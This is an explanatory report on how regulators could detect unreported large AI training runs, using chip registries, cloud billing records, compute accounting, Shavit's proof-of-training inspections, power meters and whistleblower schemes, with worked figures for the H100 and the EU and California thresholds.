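Nvidia could try this now with Megaspeed by matching the identifiers its inspectors read against those of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed imported, and letting an independent auditor check the result. That would show whether 50,000 chips are missing or none.

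## What a count of chips reveals about unnotified runs

Suppose a complete registry showed a regulator that exactly three companies in its territory owned about 8,000 H100s each. One has spent the past year training a model with just over 10^26 FLOP and has told nobody. Another has used its chips to answer customers' questions with a model it trained two years ago. The third rents its chips out and has never asked what its customers do with them. The three companies' entries look identical because an identifier doesn't record what a chip is used for.

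The count has narrowed the search to three companies. To identify the one that trained the model, the regulator has to learn who used the chips, for how many hours and for what.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks the problem into four claims that a regulator would need to check:

- the operator really did the work it declared;
- the declared work complied with the rules;
- the operator's known chips did no other large job;
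- nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

A registry mainly helps detect hidden chips. Evaders can choose where to cheat, so the verification system is only about as strong as its weakest check. Even a perfect registry would achieve little if nobody examined how owners used the registered chips.

### The customer behind the owner

A developer could pass 10^26 FLOP using only rented chips, and the regulator would then have to identify the developer from the cloud company's records.

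Those records are fairly good. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could act as intermediaries between regulators and developers, much as banks help to detect money laundering. They could use information they already collect, such as billing records, to work out how much compute a customer had used and probably whether it was training a model or running a finished one. They could not find out what data the customer had trained on without looking at its code and data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as ready for regulators to use now.

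A cloud company can estimate the FLOP a customer has used by multiplying the chip-hours on the invoice by the FLOP each chip performs in an hour. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a customer would reach the EU's threshold after 6.9 million chip-hours and California's after 69 million. Under one proposal, cloud companies would keep a running total for each customer and raise a warning at a set fraction of the threshold. If that fraction were half, the EU warning would come at 3.5 million chip-hours, while the run was still under way.

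The name on the invoice may belong to a shell company, so cloud companies could run "know your customer" checks, as banks do, to find out who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. President Biden's executive order set out to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers who used compute on the scale of the leading developers, but President Trump revoked the order ten months after they published.

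A customer can stay below any one provider's warning level by renting from several. If it rents 2,000 H100s from each of four providers, it has 8,000 in total, but each provider sees only a quarter of them. A regulator can see the total only if all four providers send it their figures under the name of the customer's ultimate owner.

Invoices are also less informative when the developer and the cloud company are the same business or close partners, as many of the leading ones are. Heim and colleagues would count a company's use of its own chips as customer use. That closes a legal loophole, but the developer would still keep the records meant to reveal its own unnotified runs.

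Software can help distinguish training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power draw and network traffic. But if a cloud company hosted 1,000 large jobs, 100 of them training runs, and the software were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 95 training runs and 45 other jobs, so about a third of its alarms would be false. No one has systematically tested such software against customers who try to disguise their work.

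### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting compares the chip-hours an operator had available with the chip-hours it can explain. The registry supplies the first figure. An operator with 20,000 registered H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days, and its declaration for the month might look like this:

| Declared use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training a large model | 6.00 million |
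| Answering customers' questions | 5.00 million |
| Small experiments | 1.50 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 1.18 million |
| Unexplained | 0.72 million |
| Total | 14.40 million |

The unexplained 5% is equivalent to 1,000 H100s running all month, which could perform about 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the same gap appeared every month, the total after a year would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold but well below California's. No single month's gap reaches either threshold, so the regulator has to keep a running total.

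Larger operators need to account for their chip-hours more accurately, because a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of the total. An operator with a million H100s could fit a run of 10^25 FLOP into 0.08% of its chip-hours for a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP into 0.8%.

The explained hours need checking too. The large model in the table would use about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a month at 40% utilisation and would pass the EU's threshold early in the second month, so the AI Office should have a notice about it. If it has none, the operator's own accounts show that the run was not notified.

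A careful operator could hide a secret run by understating the utilisation of its declared one. Suppose the declared model needed only 4 million chip-hours, but the operator reported 6 million by claiming a utilisation of 27% instead of 40%. The false figure would look normal because it is within the usual range for language models. The other 2 million chip-hours could supply 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP for a secret model. After four months at this rate, the secret run would have passed the EU's threshold, and the operator's reports would still account for every chip-hour.

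To catch this, inspectors need their own estimate of how fast the declared job should have run on those chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an unsolved research problem. It suggests looking for signs of hidden work, such as declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, chips that use more power than those jobs need, and detailed power or temperature patterns that don't match the jobs. Asking for a job's output can help expose the crudest false claims. For example, a regulator should ask to see the forecasts if a big AI company says it spent $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations.

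### Taking snapshots of a model in training

Shavit wanted the chips themselves to record evidence of what they had computed. His scheme works like this:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly pauses it and copies the model's weights from its memory to the owner's storage. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only a piece of it.
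2. The chip calculates a hash of the snapshot, so that inspectors can tell if anyone alters the copy. It stores the hash where the owner can't edit it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and full copies of the model from several stages. Inspectors at first receive only hashes of these items.
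4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the registry, confirm their identities, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. The developer shows which transcript produced each snapshot. A computer cluster that both sides trust repeats parts of the run to test this.
6. The cluster checks whether the run obeyed the rules and reports only whether it passed.

The chip has to take snapshots at random times because an owner who knew when the next one was due could load a permitted model just beforehand. The developer should find it very hard to claim that a snapshot came from a different training run, because each one contains millions or billions of numbers that another run would almost certainly not reproduce.

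Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the cluster repeats only a sample. Suppose the developer saved the model at regular intervals, dividing the run into 100 segments. The cluster loads the model saved at the start of a segment, trains it on the listed data and compares the result with the model saved at the end. If 20 segments were false and every false segment failed the test, testing ten segments chosen at random would expose the fraud about 90% of the time.

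That would add about 10% to the computation needed for the run. Shavit points out that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip with a snapshot from an illegal run. Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips they should examine in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

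| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | 63 |
| p | Desired chance of detection | 90% |
| H | Size of the training run | 10^26 FLOP |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Chips the owner has | 1,000,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
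| Tₘ | Length of the monitoring period | 30 days |

The symbol e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The equation is easier to follow in steps:

- A chip running at full speed for a year performs aT, or about 3.15 × 10^22 FLOP. The run therefore needs H ÷ aT, or about 3,170 chips.
- These are 0.32% of the owner's million chips.
- A chip that takes a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95% chance of taking at least one in 30 days. This is the term 1 − e^(−fTₘ).
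- One random inspection therefore has about a 0.30% chance of finding a snapshot from the run.
- Raising the overall chance to 90% takes about 760 inspections. Inspectors can spread them over the year that the run lasts, which means about 63 every 30 days.

One inspector could do this in less than a year at Shavit's assumed rate of 1,000 chips a year. The example overstates the work by assuming that the chips run at 100% utilisation. At a more realistic 40%, the developer would need about 7,900 chips and more of them would contain evidence, so about 300 inspections would be enough.

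However, a snapshot from early in the run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped before reaching the limit. The calculation therefore guarantees a 90% chance of detection only for a run that continues to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the limit. To catch a run that stops at 10^26, inspectors have to set H to half that figure, which raises the total to about 1,530 inspections a year. Shavit also argues that missing a run less than twice the limit may not matter much, since extra compute improves a model only slowly. That is reasonable for a safety limit, but a company that exceeds a legal threshold by 50% and doesn't report the run has still broken the law.

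Shavit calculates that a developer who used fewer chips for longer would reduce the chance of detection by less than 5%. Each inspection would be less likely to land on one of those chips, but the inspectors would have more time. Shavit also proves that using more chips for a shorter time can only make detection more likely.

The number of inspections needed is proportional to the number of chips. If the world's estimated 57 million H100-equivalents were all H100s in one registry, finding a run of 10^26 FLOP anywhere among them would take about 44,000 inspections a year, enough work for 44 inspectors. The EU's threshold would require ten times as many. Both figures double if inspectors also need to catch runs that stop at the threshold. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

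### What nobody has yet proved

The inspection arithmetic is sound, but it depends on parts of the scheme that do not exist yet. The hardest part to develop is a reliable way to tell a true transcript from a forgery. The developer knows the real transcript, which makes it easier to write a convincing fake, and might use more computing power on the forgery than on the original run. Earlier methods of proving how a developer trained a model assumed a weaker forger, and researchers have still found ways to fool them.

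A crude forgery would present a snapshot of a model's weights as the random numbers that a new run started from. A better forgery would report a long run as many short runs, each starting where the last ended, so that none appeared to cross the threshold. Shavit proposes to prevent both by requiring every run to start from numbers that inspectors can regenerate from a short code.

Developers could also commit to their data and settings by having the chip record a hash of them before training begins. They could not easily do this for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the model produces much of the data during training.

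Even an honest transcript doesn't reproduce a run exactly, because tiny hardware differences make repeated runs diverge. Inspectors therefore have to accept an approximate match, which gives a forger some leeway. But inspectors have an advantage because the developer has to submit the transcript before knowing which tests the inspectors will use. The IAEA similarly keeps some of its methods secret.

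Chips that do other work are a more practical problem, because firmware has no simple way to tell training from, say, climate modelling. Shavit therefore accepts that owners would have to exempt some chips from taking snapshots. If the owner of a million H100s exempted 1% of them, those 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months at 40% utilisation, and inspectors would find no snapshots of it. The exempt chips would still need compute accounting or some other check.

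Shavit published the scheme in 2023. Three years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described proof of training as needing research and lacking a working prototype.

### Other ways to check the work

Researchers have since developed several alternatives. Some test whether an operator's account of its work is true, while others look for work that the operator left out:

| Method | Can it confirm declared work? | Can it expose or prevent undeclared work? | Main obstacle |
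|---|---|---|---|
| Signed usage certificates | Yes | Yes, if chips must certify everything | Owners may defeat the chip's security |
| Partial re-running | Yes | Not alone | Both sides must trust the cluster |
| Limits on links between chips | No | Yes, for large training runs | They slow some honest work |
| Power monitoring | Partly | Yes, if the hidden job is big enough | Other work can look like training |
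| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Someone has to come forward |

A signed usage certificate would be the most direct evidence. An H100 can already sign a statement about its identity and firmware. A usage certificate would also confirm that particular code and data had produced a particular model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that developers have released a limited version of such certificates as open-source software. To expose hidden work, the chip would have to issue a certificate for every job and stop the owner from deleting any.

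The chip's security might not be good enough for that. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the comparable security features of its own and AMD's processors. If inspectors discovered an unfixable flaw in 4 million H100s, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A meter inside the chip would be simpler than a certificate, since it would only have to count operations. H100s already have such counters, but their designers meant them for finding faults, and owners can access them through the firmware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could report the total in a form outsiders can verify. The regulator could then add up the readings for each owner's registered chips, although the total would include work other than training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an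 estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2034.

Partial re-running, the test that Shavit's scheme uses on transcripts, also works for chips that lack these features. Inspectors can apply it to models that answer questions as well as to training. But it tests only what the operator has declared. An operator could pass by accounting honestly for 19,000 chips while using the other 1,000 to train a secret model.

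Power meters could help inspectors find those 1,000 chips. At roughly 1.25 kW per chip, including other equipment, 20,000 chips use about 25 megawatts (MW), and the secret run would use 1.25 MW of that. If inspectors could predict the power needs of the declared work only to within 5%, they could not tell whether the run was happening. A secret run on 10,000 of the chips would be much easier to detect.

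Power readings are weak evidence of the type of work chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined operator could make training look like ordinary use by accepting a modest loss of speed. They suggest letting inspectors review the code once while recording its power use. Afterwards, the inspectors would need only the meter to check that the pattern had not changed.

Another approach would make large training runs impractical on chips that are supposed to be doing something else. Chips that train a model together must exchange a lot of data, whereas chips that answer questions in text send very little outside their own group. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within groups and slow ones between them. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s could perform only 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, well below the EU's threshold.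 Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code.

Such limits could slow models that handle images or video, because these need more data. The limits may also become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication between chips. Scher and Thiergart's version could use specialised network equipment and would not need new AI chips, so it might be possible fairly soon. O'Gara and colleagues consider encrypting the connections so an auditor could verify which chips were working together. Device identifiers would be especially useful here, because the auditor could look up the owner of every chip in the group.

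Detecting secret runs through whistleblowers requires no new technology. A secret run needs people to build the cluster, write the code and keep the chips working, and any of them might report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted 287 contributors named by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google DeepMind for Gemini. A company hiding a run would involve as few people as possible, and it may need fewer still as AI takes over more of the engineering. Regular private interviews with staff would help, because an employee could speak to an inspector without arranging a meeting that might look suspicious.

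For today's laws, the most practical combination is compute accounting, partial re-running, power meters and protection for whistleblowers, because they can all work with existing chips. A national regulator has an easier job than two rival states checking each other. It can demand invoices and records and punish a company that refuses, while rival states may not agree on who should build the cluster for re-running each other's models.

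### Hardware spread over many small sites

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that rules requiring large clusters to be registered become much weaker if a developer spreads its hardware over many small sites. The most useful response is to register chips instead of buildings, because a chip registry can show an owner's total across all sites. Training across many sites is also less efficient and needs more chips in total, which makes the developer's holdings easier to notice.

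This works only if the registry can tell that the sites belong together. A developer might buy the chips through dozens of companies, each buying too few to attract attention. Checks on who ultimately owns each company would help. Financial records would also help, because someone has to provide the $316 million that 7,900 H100s would cost. Rahman recommends auditing companies suspected of concealing purchases, much as banks and tax authorities look for payments split into small amounts.

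More sites also mean more witnesses, because people have to install and repair the machines at each one. Rahman considers whistleblower schemes particularly well suited to detecting this kind of evasion. A US programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman would like a parallel scheme for unauthorised training runs.

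Once a tip or a payment has led officials to one site, a short-notice inspection there may yield evidence about the others. Chip identifiers would speed this up, because inspectors could read them at the first site, find out who had bought the chips, and look for other deliveries to the same buyer. Rahman advises coordinating the inspections of all suspected sites, since losing one may not stop the run.

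These methods should work better against companies than against governments. Rahman rates whistleblower schemes as highly effective against private groups but not against states, which can intimidate their staff and don't have to explain their spending to a bank. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks somewhat higher against states, at "medium".

### The falling compute needed for a given capability

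Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute each year. Rahman cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three annually. The table shows how the compute needed to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall if that rate continued. The last two columns use the earlier examples of an owner with a million H100s and an operator with 20,000.

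| Years from now | Compute needed | H100s for a year-long run | Shavit's inspections per year | Share of 20,000 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 760 | 40% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2,600 | 2,300 | 13% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 880 | 6,900 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 21,000 | 1.5% |

The model would fall below California's threshold after one year and below the EU's after three. Even if legislators lowered the thresholds to match, the unexplained 5% in the accounting example, which is too small to hide such a run today, would be large enough within two years. Chips also provide about 37% more computing power per dollar each year, so the cost of the hardware would fall faster than the number of FLOP.

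Developers can also add capabilities without a large new training run. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the original run's compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is at most 79 H100s for a year, too few to stand out in any registry. A model can also give better answers by doing more computation on each question, which adds nothing to its training total.

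A chip count is more helpful against distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The developer could keep the large model private and sell only the small one, which might be below the threshold. But the developer would still have needed 7,900 H100s for a year to train the large model, and compute accounting could reveal that it had used those chip-hours.

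*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that rules based only on training compute will need constant adjustment and, eventually, direct tests of what models can do. A regulator could use such tests to identify which models matter, but someone would still have to find the models that companies don't submit. Counting chips works best for finding the largest runs, which are also the most likely to produce capabilities nobody has seen before.

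*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats verification as a way to gain time, since it considers keeping a given capability out of reach forever impractical. Regulators would watch the most advanced models closely so that governments and companies could prepare defences before the same abilities became cheap. By the table's figures, they would have about two years before a model that now takes 7,900 H100s needed fewer than 900.
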